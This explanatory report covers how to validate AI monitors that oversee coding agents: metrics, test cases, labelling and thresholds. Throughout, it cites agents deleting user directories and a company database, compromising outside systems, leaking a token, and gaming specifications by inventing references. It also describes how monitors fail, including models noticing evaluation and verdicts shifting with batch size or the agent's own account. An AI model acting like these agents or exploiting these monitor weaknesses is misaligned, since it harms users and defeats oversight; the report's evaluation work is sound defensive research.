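# Validating AI systems that monitor other AI systems

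## What AI monitors do and what it means to validate one

An AI monitor is an automated system that checks another AI system in use and flags cases that need attention. Companies depend on monitors because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by issuing commands on a computer, now produce far more activity than people can read. Validating a monitor means gathering evidence on whether it does this job. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an outside assessor examine whether the monitor covers the activity that matters, whether it reliably flags harmful behaviour, and whether people then review and escalate the flags properly. Validation includes this last check because a flag has no effect until a person or a program acts on it.

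### From a deleted folder to a figure for the board

In a July 2026 note reposted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained why the company's coding agent, Codex, had deleted some users' files. The agent, running on the model GPT-5.6, tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining HOME, the variable that stores the location of a user's own files, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access and were running it without a sandbox (a walled-off area where a program can do little damage) or automatic review.

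Suppose an agent makes the same mistake at a company that monitors its agents. The agent leaves a transcript of its reasoning, its commands and their results. The monitor is a second language model, and the share of agent activity that reaches it is called its coverage. If the transcript reaches the monitor, the monitor reads it and flags a deletion that nobody asked for. There are thousands of other flags, so a second-stage filter ranks this one and may discard it. If the flag survives, a human reviewer opens the transcript, compares the deletion with what the engineer wanted, and decides whether to escalate the case, which means passing it on for investigation or action. Someone then restores the files and perhaps switches the agent off. At the end of the quarter, someone else counts the escalated cases and reports one destructive action to the board.

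The case can drop out at any of those steps. Wherever that happens, the board sees a figure of zero instead of one and can't tell from it where the case was lost.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures that the AI developer Anthropic has published about its most-used internal platform. Monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of those flagged, or one in 2,000. Automated filtering and summarising determine which flagged transcripts people review, so a test of the monitor alone would leave most of the narrowing unexamined.

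The steps also take time. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, and that Pistillo and colleagues cite, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours later. Part of such a delay may be ordinary caution. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, says that a flag means the agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent went against its instructions.

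### Watcher models and drift detectors

In this report, a monitor is a language model or smaller classifier that reads another system's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions and judges them. Each verdict is about a particular transcript, so a person can check it by reading that transcript.

A drift detector is a statistical test that compares recent data with data from a reference period and warns when the two differ by more than chance would explain. For example, a detector for a model that sorts insurance claims might store the distribution of claim sizes from the months when the insurer tested the model. Each week it computes the distance between that distribution and the latest one, and it warns the insurer if the distance passes a threshold. Other detectors track the model's outputs or, where the true results eventually become known, its accuracy.

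A flag from this kind of detector means that conditions now differ from those in which the insurer tested the model. It does not identify any claim that the model got wrong, and the model may still be working well. A tester therefore has to score the detector on periods of time instead of individual claims, checking whether a change that mattered occurred in each period and whether the detector warned of it.

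### Reviewing after the event and blocking before it

Most of the published detail on AI monitors concerns reviewing actions after an agent has carried them out. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, calls this "offline" monitoring. The monitoring service in OpenAI's developer guide also lags behind the agent. It can stop some conversations, but OpenAI warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action.

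How much this matters depends on how quickly the action does harm. If an agent slowly distorts a research project, there are days in which to catch it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a coding agent that deleted the entire database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds in April 2026. No human reviewer works that fast. The hosting company, Railway, later said that it had restored the data.

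A blocking monitor checks an action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A classifier checks each tool call (a single operation the agent wants to perform) and aims to block anything irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

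Blocking also has drawbacks. The classifier has to judge a command before anyone can see the result, whereas an offline watcher model can read the whole transcript. Pistillo and colleagues add that blocking monitors generally stop individual actions, so an agent can keep looking for a workaround, and that more aggressive blocking would probably slow the work down. Companies can combine blocking with offline monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company put a classifier into its higher-risk training environments and extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

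Whether a monitor works offline or blocks actions changes what counts as a good result. A false alarm from an offline monitor takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while one from a blocking monitor interrupts legitimate work. Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through approval prompts. That is a much lower bar than catching everything, but it is reasonable to include because the classifier replaces that user's approvals.

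### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Whatever the arrangement, a monitor's verdict on a case can turn out in four ways.

| | Truly bad case | Harmless case |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor raises a flag** | Caught | False alarm |
| **Monitor raises no flag** | Missed | Correctly passed |

The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall is the share of truly bad cases that the monitor flags: caught ÷ (caught + missed). The miss rate is one minus recall.
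- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags: false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correctly passed). Specificity is one minus this rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad: caught ÷ (caught + false alarms).
- The base rate is how common truly bad cases are in the traffic: (caught + missed) ÷ all cases.

People often confuse recall with precision. If a monitor flags ten folder deletions, all of them wrong, its precision is 100%. If the agents also wrongly deleted ninety folders that the monitor didn't flag, its recall is 10%. Precision also depends on the base rate. When bad cases are very rare, even a small false alarm rate can fill the review queue with harmless cases.

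Precision is easier for a company to measure than recall. It depends only on the top row of the table, and reviewers can estimate it by reading a representative sample of flags. Recall also depends on the "missed" cell, and the normal pipeline doesn't bring those cases to anyone's attention. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, but this figure gives neither precision nor recall. It is the top row's share of all traffic, and it would be the same if every flag were a false alarm.

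All of these ratios depend on how "truly bad" is defined. Testers score a monitor against a verdict called the reference label, and reasonable people can disagree about what that verdict should be. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour includes an agent that deleted remote git branches (lines of work in a code repository on a server) after misreading an instruction, and one that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes both to overeagerness. If a monitor's job is to catch deliberate sabotage, the deleted branches might count as harmless, and the monitor would be correct not to flag them. A monitor for destructive actions should flag them.

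### Why this is harder than testing a payroll program

Little about testing a payroll program carries over to testing an AI monitor. A payroll tester can work out the right pay for any employee, run the program and compare the results. The right answer will also be the same next month unless the rules change.

Bad cases are rare. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found three incidents in which its models had compromised real organisations' systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A random sample of a thousand of those runs would most likely contain no bad cases, so a monitor that never raised a flag would get a perfect score on it. Developers therefore write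 their own bad cases. According to GovAI, both OpenAI and Anthropic use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take. The resulting estimate of recall is informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

Nobody knows the full number of bad cases either. Anthropic's count later rose to four after a scan of 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and a fifth case could still be undetected. The total also depends on what is counted, since Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four separate runs, which could be counted as one incident or four bad transcripts.

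Without knowing the total number of bad cases, a company can only measure recall against the ones it already has, which can overstate the monitor's recall. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this shows little if employees catch only the obvious cases. The objection seems right, because the reported figure would be 100% no matter how many bad cases both the monitor and the employees missed.

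The monitored system also keeps changing. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers continually fine-tune their internal models, connect them to new workflows and give them different tools and permissions. A recall figure measured in March describes how well the monitor performed on the agent in use then. By June, a new model may be making different mistakes with access to different files, and the monitor may perform worse even though its code hasn't changed.

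### What NIST found when it asked practitioners

The most systematic account of these difficulties is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as report AI 800-4. It covers the monitoring of AI systems after release, including the validation of monitors. The team drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, partly with the help of three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, with 33 specialists from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 attendees respectively. (The stated total is over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) By the cut-off in June 2025, the reading list had grown to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same scheme.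 Nobody recorded the sessions, so the participants' words come from notes and are near-verbatim.

The scheme has six categories, which sort monitoring by its purpose.

| Category | Question | A difficulty that practitioners or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift without good reference labels |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
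| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and directives? | A complicated and shifting set of policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Defining measures of benefit |

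Drift detectors fall mostly under functionality. Watcher models that look for sabotage or deception fit best under security. The literature in that category notes that an AI system might behave differently when it is aware of the monitoring, a problem that payroll testers do not face. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap.

For anyone validating a monitor, the more useful finding concerns whether the monitoring methods themselves can be trusted. Participants described an unmet need for standards and guidelines, and one cited "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against." Another asked whether commercial monitoring tools were available, and then asked, "Has anyone assessed them?" A third said that the field ignores the uncertainty in monitoring results. The papers raise similar concerns, including one cited by Rao and colleagues, which warns that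 performance measures can mislead without standard metrics.

This is evidence of what practitioners found missing in the spring of 2025. Rao and colleagues did not test any tools, and their literature search closed before the 2026 disclosures from Anthropic and OpenAI. Later tests have partly answered the participant's question. Charnock and colleagues report that a staff member at METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitors from the inside and found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company. Apollo Research, which produced the *Handoff* report, has planted failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to see which ones Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's equivalent for Codex would miss. Those tests cover particular monitors at two companies, while Rao and colleagues describe a fast-growing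 market of proprietary and open-source tools. When they published, customers in that market had no trusted common standard to hold vendors to.

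## Choosing the cases and verdicts to test a monitor against

Measuring a monitor's recall or false alarm rate requires choosing the cases to run it on and deciding which verdict on each case counts as right. Either choice can change the result even if the monitor stays the same. A vendor that tests on obvious cases, or leaves out the debatable ones, will report a higher recall than a customer is likely to see.

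Test cases come from four sources: past incidents, real traffic labelled by experts, seeded cases, and transcripts generated by a language model. Each can mislead in a different way, so a company usually needs more than one.

### Past incidents and labelled traffic

Past incidents are real, and the company usually knows what harm followed. A monitor that would miss a repeat of last year's deleted database has an obvious fault. But an incident log holds only what somebody noticed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and counted a failure only if the developer corrected the agent or pushed back in the chat. If a developer silently threw the agent's code away, the failure wasn't counted. Of the 16,118 failures that survived the team's checks, 90.5% wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust without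 doing irreversible damage. A test set built from such complaints would mostly measure whether a monitor notices annoyances, and it would contain none of the damage that developers never discovered.

A random sample of real traffic also includes transcripts that nobody has complained about, so experts read those as well. It is the best source of harmless cases, which are needed to estimate the false alarm rate, but it usually contains too few bad cases to estimate recall. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same shortage. The researchers were building scanners to search agents' transcripts for flawed test runs. Their ordinary transcripts contained few clear violations, so they altered the agents' tasks and prompts to produce more.

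### Seeded and generated cases

To make a seeded test case, a tester takes a harmless piece of work, makes it bad in a known way and mixes it in with real work. Testers can make as many bad cases as they need this way, but two comparisons from neighbouring fields suggest that seeded cases are easier to catch than real bad ones.

In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed hardware designs, some of which contained bugs. The real bugs were mistakes that language models had made when writing the code, and the artificial ones were small edits to correct code, such as a swapped operator. On the same designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%), possibly because a swapped operator is a single visible change, whereas a real bug is in code that a model wrote to look right. The artificial bugs also provided no new information about false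 alarms, because the correct designs were the same in both conditions.

The gap is wider in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tests a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers it scores as doubtful. The researchers planted 480 errors of eight kinds in correct answers. For the kinds of error that a language model had to judge, the system withheld 70–90% of the planted cases, but it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that arose naturally. Even the figure for planted errors overstates how well the system detects them, since it also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the same answers with no error in them. A tester should therefore also run the unaltered original, and count a detection only if the monitor flags the altered version and passes the original.

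A seeded case can also be odd if the agent's reasoning doesn't lead up to the planted command, or if no engineer would type that command. A watcher model might then flag the case for its oddness without recognising the harm. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, so a watcher model might also recognise a staged transcript. The same doubt applies to the synthetic attacks AI companies use.

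Language models can write thousands of failure cases, and there is fairly good evidence that these are realistic. For *CORRECT* (2025), people reviewed an equal mix of generated and real failures by teams of AI agents, and judged 47.1% of the generated failures and 42.3% of the real ones to be real. *Aegis* (2025) compares the texts statistically and finds that its generated failures are about as far from a real dataset (0.521) as two real datasets are from each other (0.490). Both results measure resemblance, and neither establishes that generated failures are as hard for a monitor to catch as real ones. *RTLReviewBench* did measure this for its artificial bugs.

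Even when each test case is convincing, the set can contain the wrong mix. *DataTrace* (2026) compared faults that researchers injected into data pipelines with ten real incidents and found that the two sets had no type of fault in common. The real incidents were almost all logic errors with no visible symptom. Even so, the AI agents looking for the faults ranked in the same order on both sets. Ten incidents are weak evidence, but if this result holds for monitors, artificial cases are a reasonable way to choose between two products but a poor way to estimate how much either will catch.

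A company should therefore report recall separately for each source, because a combined figure depends on how many cases the tester included from each. For example, a monitor that catches 95% of seeded cases and 60% of past incidents would have a combined recall of about 78% on a test with equal numbers of each, and a higher one if the test had more seeded cases.

### Writing the labelling rule

Somebody also has to decide which cases are bad, even when the cases are artificial and seem to come with a verdict. In *RTLReviewBench*, most models appeared to miss 30–50% of one group of bugs until the researchers audited the simulation that supplied the verdicts.

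*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines eleven kinds of misbehaviour by coding agents precisely enough to score them automatically. An agent commits "File Delete" if it removes at least one file from the original repository without being asked to, and a program checks this by comparing the files before and after the run. The definition is clear but narrow. It covers only the repository, so it would not count the Codex agent's deletion of a user's home directory, though a separate rule about changes to the environment might. It also doesn't count a file that the agent deletes and then restores.

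For people labelling transcripts to test a monitor of destructive actions, a rule might read:

> Label the transcript "bad" if the agent deleted or overwrote data that existed before the session and the user had not requested or approved this. It is still bad if the agent later restored the data. Ignore temporary files the agent made. Judge only by what the transcript shows. If it does not show whether the user approved, choose "can't tell".

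The last two sentences guard against two mistakes that Tang and colleagues found in the language model they used to pick out failures. It penalised agents for breaking its own standard of good behaviour when the developer had not objected, and it blamed them on the basis of files it could not see. A second check rejected 46% of its findings. People can make both mistakes too. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), which examines students' conversations with chatbots, the labellers wrote one sentence for each ambiguous case, pointing to the passage or the student's note that had decided the label. This takes little time and gives labellers who disagree something specific to discuss.

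People seldom get a rule right before they have used it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picked out the names of people and things in tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they kept changing those criteria as they graded. Some added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two people began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said one participant. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift.

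The researchers in one study suspect that criteria never fully settle, because people adapt them to whatever the model produces. That may be too pessimistic, given that their participants had at most 40 minutes each. Two researchers on Tang's team revised their categories over three rounds, changing four in the second and merging two in the third, and then found nothing more to change. A new model that fails in new ways could still require changes to settled criteria.

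A team can label a practice batch first, revise its rule for what counts as "bad", and then relabel the early cases with the final version. It should finalize the rule before running the monitor. Otherwise, people who have seen which cases the monitor missed can change the rule so that those misses count as correct passes.

### Measuring agreement between labellers

At least two people should label the same cases blind, which means without seeing each other's verdicts, the monitor's verdict or which cases are seeded. How often they agree is a test of the rule as well as of the labellers. Suppose that A and B label 100 transcripts:

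| | B: bad | B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **A: bad** | 5 | 3 |
| **A: harmless** | 2 | 90 |

They agree on 95 cases, so their raw agreement is 95%. Most of this comes from the harmless cases, where two people who barely read the transcripts would also agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. A calls 8% of the cases bad and B calls 7% bad. If they handed out verdicts at random at those rates, both would say "bad" on 0.08 × 0.07 = 0.0056 of the cases and both would say "harmless" on 0.92 × 0.93 = 0.8556, which makes 0.8612 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

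(0.95 − 0.8612) ÷ (1 − 0.8612) = 0.64

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If B had called every case harmless while A still called eight bad, their raw agreement would be 92% and their kappa would be 0.

A third figure is agreement on the flagged cases. A and B gave 15 "bad" verdicts between them, and 10 of those matched (five cases, counted once for each person), which is 67%. This matters most for recall, which depends entirely on the bad cases. If B were a monitor and A's verdicts were the reference labels, B's recall would be five out of eight, or 63%, even though B may be a good expert. A real monitor scored against A alone could lose just as much recall because of differences of opinion.

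Tang and colleagues report raw agreement but not kappa, because kappa can be low when one label dominates, even if the labellers mostly agree. The balance of labels does affect kappa. If A and B still disagreed on five cases but agreed on 48 bad and 47 harmless ones, kappa would be 0.90 rather than 0.64. But raw agreement is least informative when bad cases are rare, so for a monitor it makes more sense to report both, as *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) does. Kappa is also sensitive to single verdicts when there are few bad cases. If A had changed its verdict to "harmless" on one case that only A had called bad, kappa would have risen from 0.64 to 0.69. A test set needs dozens of bad cases before these figures are stable.

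Agreement also depends on how fine a distinction the label requires. The two researchers who labelled a sample for Tang and colleagues agreed 92% of the time on whether a failure had a visible resolution, but only 71% of the time on how severe the damage was. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, three language models applied the same labelling guide to 523 passages from agents' transcripts. All three chose the same category and sub-category for 330 passages (63%), and they agreed more often on the broad category alone. A company that grades severity on five levels should expect more disputes than one that records only whether the case needed a person's attention.

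### When experts reasonably differ

Even with a good rule, labellers will sometimes disagree. For example, they could reasonably disagree about whether an agent that deletes a branch of code after an ambiguous instruction has done what the user asked. The usual remedy is a majority vote. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people labelled 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer, and the majority decided. The vote discarded little information because agreement was high (0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's that works for more than two labellers). On more debatable questions it discards more, because a two-to-one split gets the same label as a unanimous verdict.

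Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that the problem starts earlier, with instructions that make each person pick a single answer. If ten experts split five to five, they may all be certain and disagree, or all ten may think either verdict is defensible and have picked one because they had to. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the experts' real views from these forced choices unless the instructions say what to do when both answers seem reasonable. The simplest fix is to add a "maybe" option that experts must choose in that situation. Alternatively, experts can tick every verdict they find defensible. For each case, the tester then takes the difference between the share of experts who would accept "bad" and the share of the model's repeated runs that would, squares it, and averages the results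 over all the cases.

This can change which model a company buys. Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced answers sometimes led to one that performed worse, by up to 31%, than the judge their own method picked. That figure is less certain than the proof because it rests partly on simulation. The datasets held only people's forced answers, so the team had to assume a range of possibilities for what those people would have ticked.

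A test set can keep the full range of expert verdicts on each case, whereas in live use someone has to settle each dispute and act. The tester can then calculate recall with and without the disputed cases. Suppose all the experts call 40 cases bad, and the monitor flags 36 of them. On another 20 cases, some experts would accept "bad" and others would not, and the monitor flags eight. Its recall is 90% on the clear cases and 73% if the disputed ones also count as bad. Which figure matters more depends on the monitor's purpose. A hospital, for example, might want a flag on anything that one competent doctor would worry about.

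### Letting a model supply the reference labels

Expert labels are expensive, so companies will want a language model to produce some of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to check whether that is justified. At least three people label the same set of cases, and 50 to 100 cases are usually enough. The tester sets one person aside and checks, for each case, whether the model or that person agrees with more of the others. Ties count for both. The model beats that person if the share of cases it wins is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for how much cheaper the model is. The tester repeats this for each person, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of the people.

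At least one of the six models tested passed on nine of the ten datasets, given the right prompt. Those models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so the procedure is more useful than the scores. On images of skin lesions, the models passed when the question was about colour and struggled when it was about shape. Similarly, a model that labels file deletions well may label deception poorly, so each task needs its own test.

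Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the human labelers are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, because experts are more expensive. This gives the model the most leeway where the human labels are best. They also accept other values when there is a good reason, such as the consequences of mistakes. That supports a stricter allowance here, because errors in the reference labels affect every rate the company reports. But with an allowance below 0.05, all four models they checked failed on every dataset but one.

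Rare bad cases cause a worse problem, because a model that called every transcript harmless could pass. Calderon and colleagues point out that on one of their tasks, where 89% of the cases had the same correct label, a model that always gave that label would pass because it would tie on nearly every case. They fix this by weighting each case by the inverse of how common its label is. With five bad cases in 100, each bad case gets a weight of 20 and each harmless one about 1.05, so the two groups count equally. By their formula, though, those 100 cases then carry only as much information as 19 equally weighted ones, so the company still has to find more bad cases.

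### Keeping test cases away from the people who tune the monitor

A team with a good set of labelled cases will want to use them to improve the monitor. One participant whom Shankar and colleagues observed was excited to realise that the graded outputs could go into the judge's prompt as examples. The idea is sensible, since nearly all the models Calderon and colleagues tested improved when the prompt included four worked examples. But a monitor that has seen a case with the right answer will probably get it right, so its score on that case doesn't show how well it will do on new ones.

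Developers should divide the cases into development and test sets before tuning the monitor. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* used its artificial violations only to develop the scanners and kept them out of the final test. Cases from the same incident or template should stay in the same set. Claude Opus 4.7's four attacks on the same company's website belong together, for example, as do variants that a model paraphrased from one original. If near-copies fall in both sets, the monitor will in effect have been tuned on test cases.

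Test cases can also leak without anyone copying them into a prompt. This happens when developers use them to choose the threshold at which the monitor raises a flag, or when they try six prompts and keep the one with the best test score. A company that builds its monitor on another company's language model usually can't inspect the training data, so any public benchmark is suspect because the model may have been trained on it. The final test should therefore rely on private cases or on cases more recent than the model.

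A case may count towards a monitor's reported figures only if nobody has used it, or another case from the same incident or template, to write the monitor's prompt, train the monitor, set its threshold or choose between versions. If someone changes the monitor because of a test case it missed, that case moves permanently to the tuning set, and the team has to find a replacement.

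## Measuring how often a watcher model is wrong

Once the test cases and their verdicts are fixed, the tester runs the watcher model on every case and calculates its recall and false alarm rate. Both figures matter, because a watcher model that flags every case has a recall of 100%.

### Trading misses for false alarms

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples. The samples come in pairs, with a bad response and a harmless response to the same task, so a monitor can't score well just by recognising suspicious requests. There are three kinds of misbehaviour:

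- Safety and permission violations (1,172 samples), such as insecure code.
- Sycophancy and bias (962), where a hint in the prompt leads a model to a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues kept a case only if the model had answered correctly without the hint.
- Specification gaming (876), where a model appears to complete a task by exploiting a loophole. In one example, the prompt mentions that nobody will check the references, and the model invents them.

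Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation between the two rates was only moderate (−0.54). Some models were worse than others on both rates, so the choice of model still matters.

Changing the prompt usually lowered one error rate and raised the other. When Yang and colleagues asked the monitors to quote evidence of misbehaviour, Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. A simple way to judge such a change is by informedness, which is recall (the share of misbehaviour caught) minus the false alarm rate. It is 0 for a monitor that flags at random and 1 for a perfect one. Gemini's informedness fell from 0.49 to 0.35, so the new prompt made it flag more of everything but distinguish misbehaviour from acceptable behaviour less well. For Qwen3-14B, both error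 rates fell, and informedness rose from 0.31 to 0.44. A new prompt can therefore improve a monitor, but the miss rate alone doesn't show whether it has.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on up to 153,581 samples, none of which involved specification gaming. They then tested it on code with the kinds of fault it had seen in training and on code with specification gaming.

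| Training data | Safety violations in code: missed / false alarms | Specification gaming in code: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% / 29% | 49% / 35% |
| Safety violations in code | 0% / 3% | 86% / 6% |
| Questions testing sycophancy and bias | 21% / 67% | 7% / 89% |
| All the training data | 0% / 2% | 70% / 7% |

Training on safety violations in code almost eliminated errors on that kind of fault but made the model miss far more specification gaming. Training on sycophancy questions reduced misses on every kind of fault, but the model also flagged most of the harmless code, and its informedness on safety violations in code stayed at 0.12.

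The last row is less clear. Missed gaming rose from 49% to 70%, which Yang and colleagues treat as a failure to generalise, but false alarms fell from 35% to 7%, so informedness rose slightly, from 0.16 to 0.23. The model had become less likely to flag gaming and a little better at recognising it. Neither version would be much use for monitoring gaming, but a customer who saw only the 0% miss rate on safety violations would not know that.

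Most of the 22 models were cheap, and newer models have since overtaken them, so the ranking is out of date. The false alarm rates are also probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic, because many of the harmless samples are responses to prompts designed to elicit misbehavior.

### Monitors that only become more suspicious

A monitor's recall can also rise because of how much it reads at once. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) studied blocking monitors that approve or reject a batch of planned actions before any of them run. They took correct plans for two kinds of agent, including one that handles retail orders, and replaced one action in each with a wrong one that the system would still accept, such as cancelling another customer's order. Six models then judged the altered and original plans, seeing only the last one, two, three, five or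 eight actions.

With eight actions to review instead of one, Llama 3.3 70B caught more of the bad retail plans (97%, up from 76.5%) but also rejected more of the correct ones (93.5%, or 29 of 31, up from 41.9%). Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on single actions, catching 98.5% of bad plans and wrongly rejecting 3.2% of correct ones, but with eight actions it rejected every plan. All six models had their highest informedness (the catch rate minus the false rejection rate) at one or two actions.

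Han and colleagues traced much of this to missing information. A monitor that reviews a batch of actions before any of them run doesn't have the result of an earlier lookup, so it can't confirm that a later refund goes to the right order. When they supplied those results, Llama's wrongful rejection rate for batches of eight actions fell from 93.5% to 29%. Adding filler text did not help. The finding therefore applies to monitors that approve actions in batches, and does not show that offline monitors do worse on long transcripts, which include the results.

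An agent's account of its own work can have a similar effect. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations that came with increasingly detailed descriptions of how an assistant had verified them. The most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while the two Claude models barely changed. The usual worry is that a confident description makes a checker miss errors, but the checkers still caught at least 99% of them, although the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always on the page.

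A tester should present harmless cases in the form the monitor will see in use, with the same batch size and the same explanations from the agent. Otherwise the measured false alarm rate may be far too low.

### Severity scores and thresholds

Many watcher models give a score rather than a yes or no, and the company chooses the score at which to flag a case. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 models that scored 2,904 trajectories, which are records of an agent's whole session. The scale runs from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm).

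The researchers started with real coding sessions. An AI agent edited each one to insert a failure of a chosen severity, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion, and a filter removed edits that looked implausible. The researchers told each watcher model which kind of failure to grade, but not what the agent had inserted or where.

The reference scores came from a separate set of models that did know what the editor had inserted. Apollo Research adjusted this scoring process until it matched the researchers' judgement in 99 of 100 cases they read. Apollo Research acknowledges that the setup is still circular, because a model does well by agreeing with other language models. The study is therefore better evidence of how the models differ than of which one is right.

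Two of its examples show how large the differences can be. In the first, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, making hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In the second, an agent saved a website token in a shared file, correctly noting that tokens of this type are public.

| | Unrequested production run | Public token in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
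| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

A company using GPT-5.4 could set its threshold at 7, which would flag the production run but not the token. If it switched to Opus 4.8 and kept that threshold, it would flag neither. A threshold of 4 or 5 would separate the two cases with Opus 4.8, but would flag both with GPT-5.4. No threshold separates them with Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, since each model gave both cases the same score.

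These two cases make GPT-5.5 look less accurate than it was overall. Across all the trajectories, its scores were closer to the reference than any other single model's, with an average gap of 0.9 points. But the general pattern holds in the full results, where Claude models tended to give low scores and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high ones.

Apollo Research found that a model can score mild failures too high and serious ones too low, so adding a point or two to every Claude score wouldn't solve the problem. Averaging several runs of the same model doesn't help much either, because every run has the same bias. Averaging scores from different companies' models worked modestly better. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 together had an average gap of 0.85. Any new model or combination needs its own threshold, which the tester can find by scoring one set of labelled cases and calculating recall and the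 false alarm rate at each possible cut-off.

### What a combined score hides

Combining the two rates into one number makes it easier to compare many models. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, multiplies recall by specificity. A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its specificity is 0, and one that flags nothing scores 0 because its recall is 0. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the most that random flagging can achieve.

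Guan and colleagues score monitors by multiplying recall by specificity. They chose this over the more common F1 score, which combines recall with precision, because they wanted to compare agents that misbehave at different rates, and F1 depends on the base rate. A monitor with 99% recall and 99% specificity has an F1 of 0.99 if half the cases are bad, but about 0.02 if one in 10,000 is.

But multiplying recall by specificity can give very different monitors the same score. A monitor with 90% recall and 50% specificity scores 0.45, and it misses a tenth of the bad cases and flags half of the harmless ones. One with 50% recall and 90% specificity also scores 0.45, but it misses half of the bad cases and flags only a tenth of the harmless ones.

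The score can rank a useful monitor below a coin flip. A monitor that catches only 20% of bad cases but flags just 0.1% of harmless ones scores 0.2 × 0.999, or about 0.20. In a million trajectories with 100 bad ones, it would find 20 of them among roughly 1,000 false alarms, which reviewers could work through. The coin flip scores 0.25 but would find 50 among about 500,000 false alarms.

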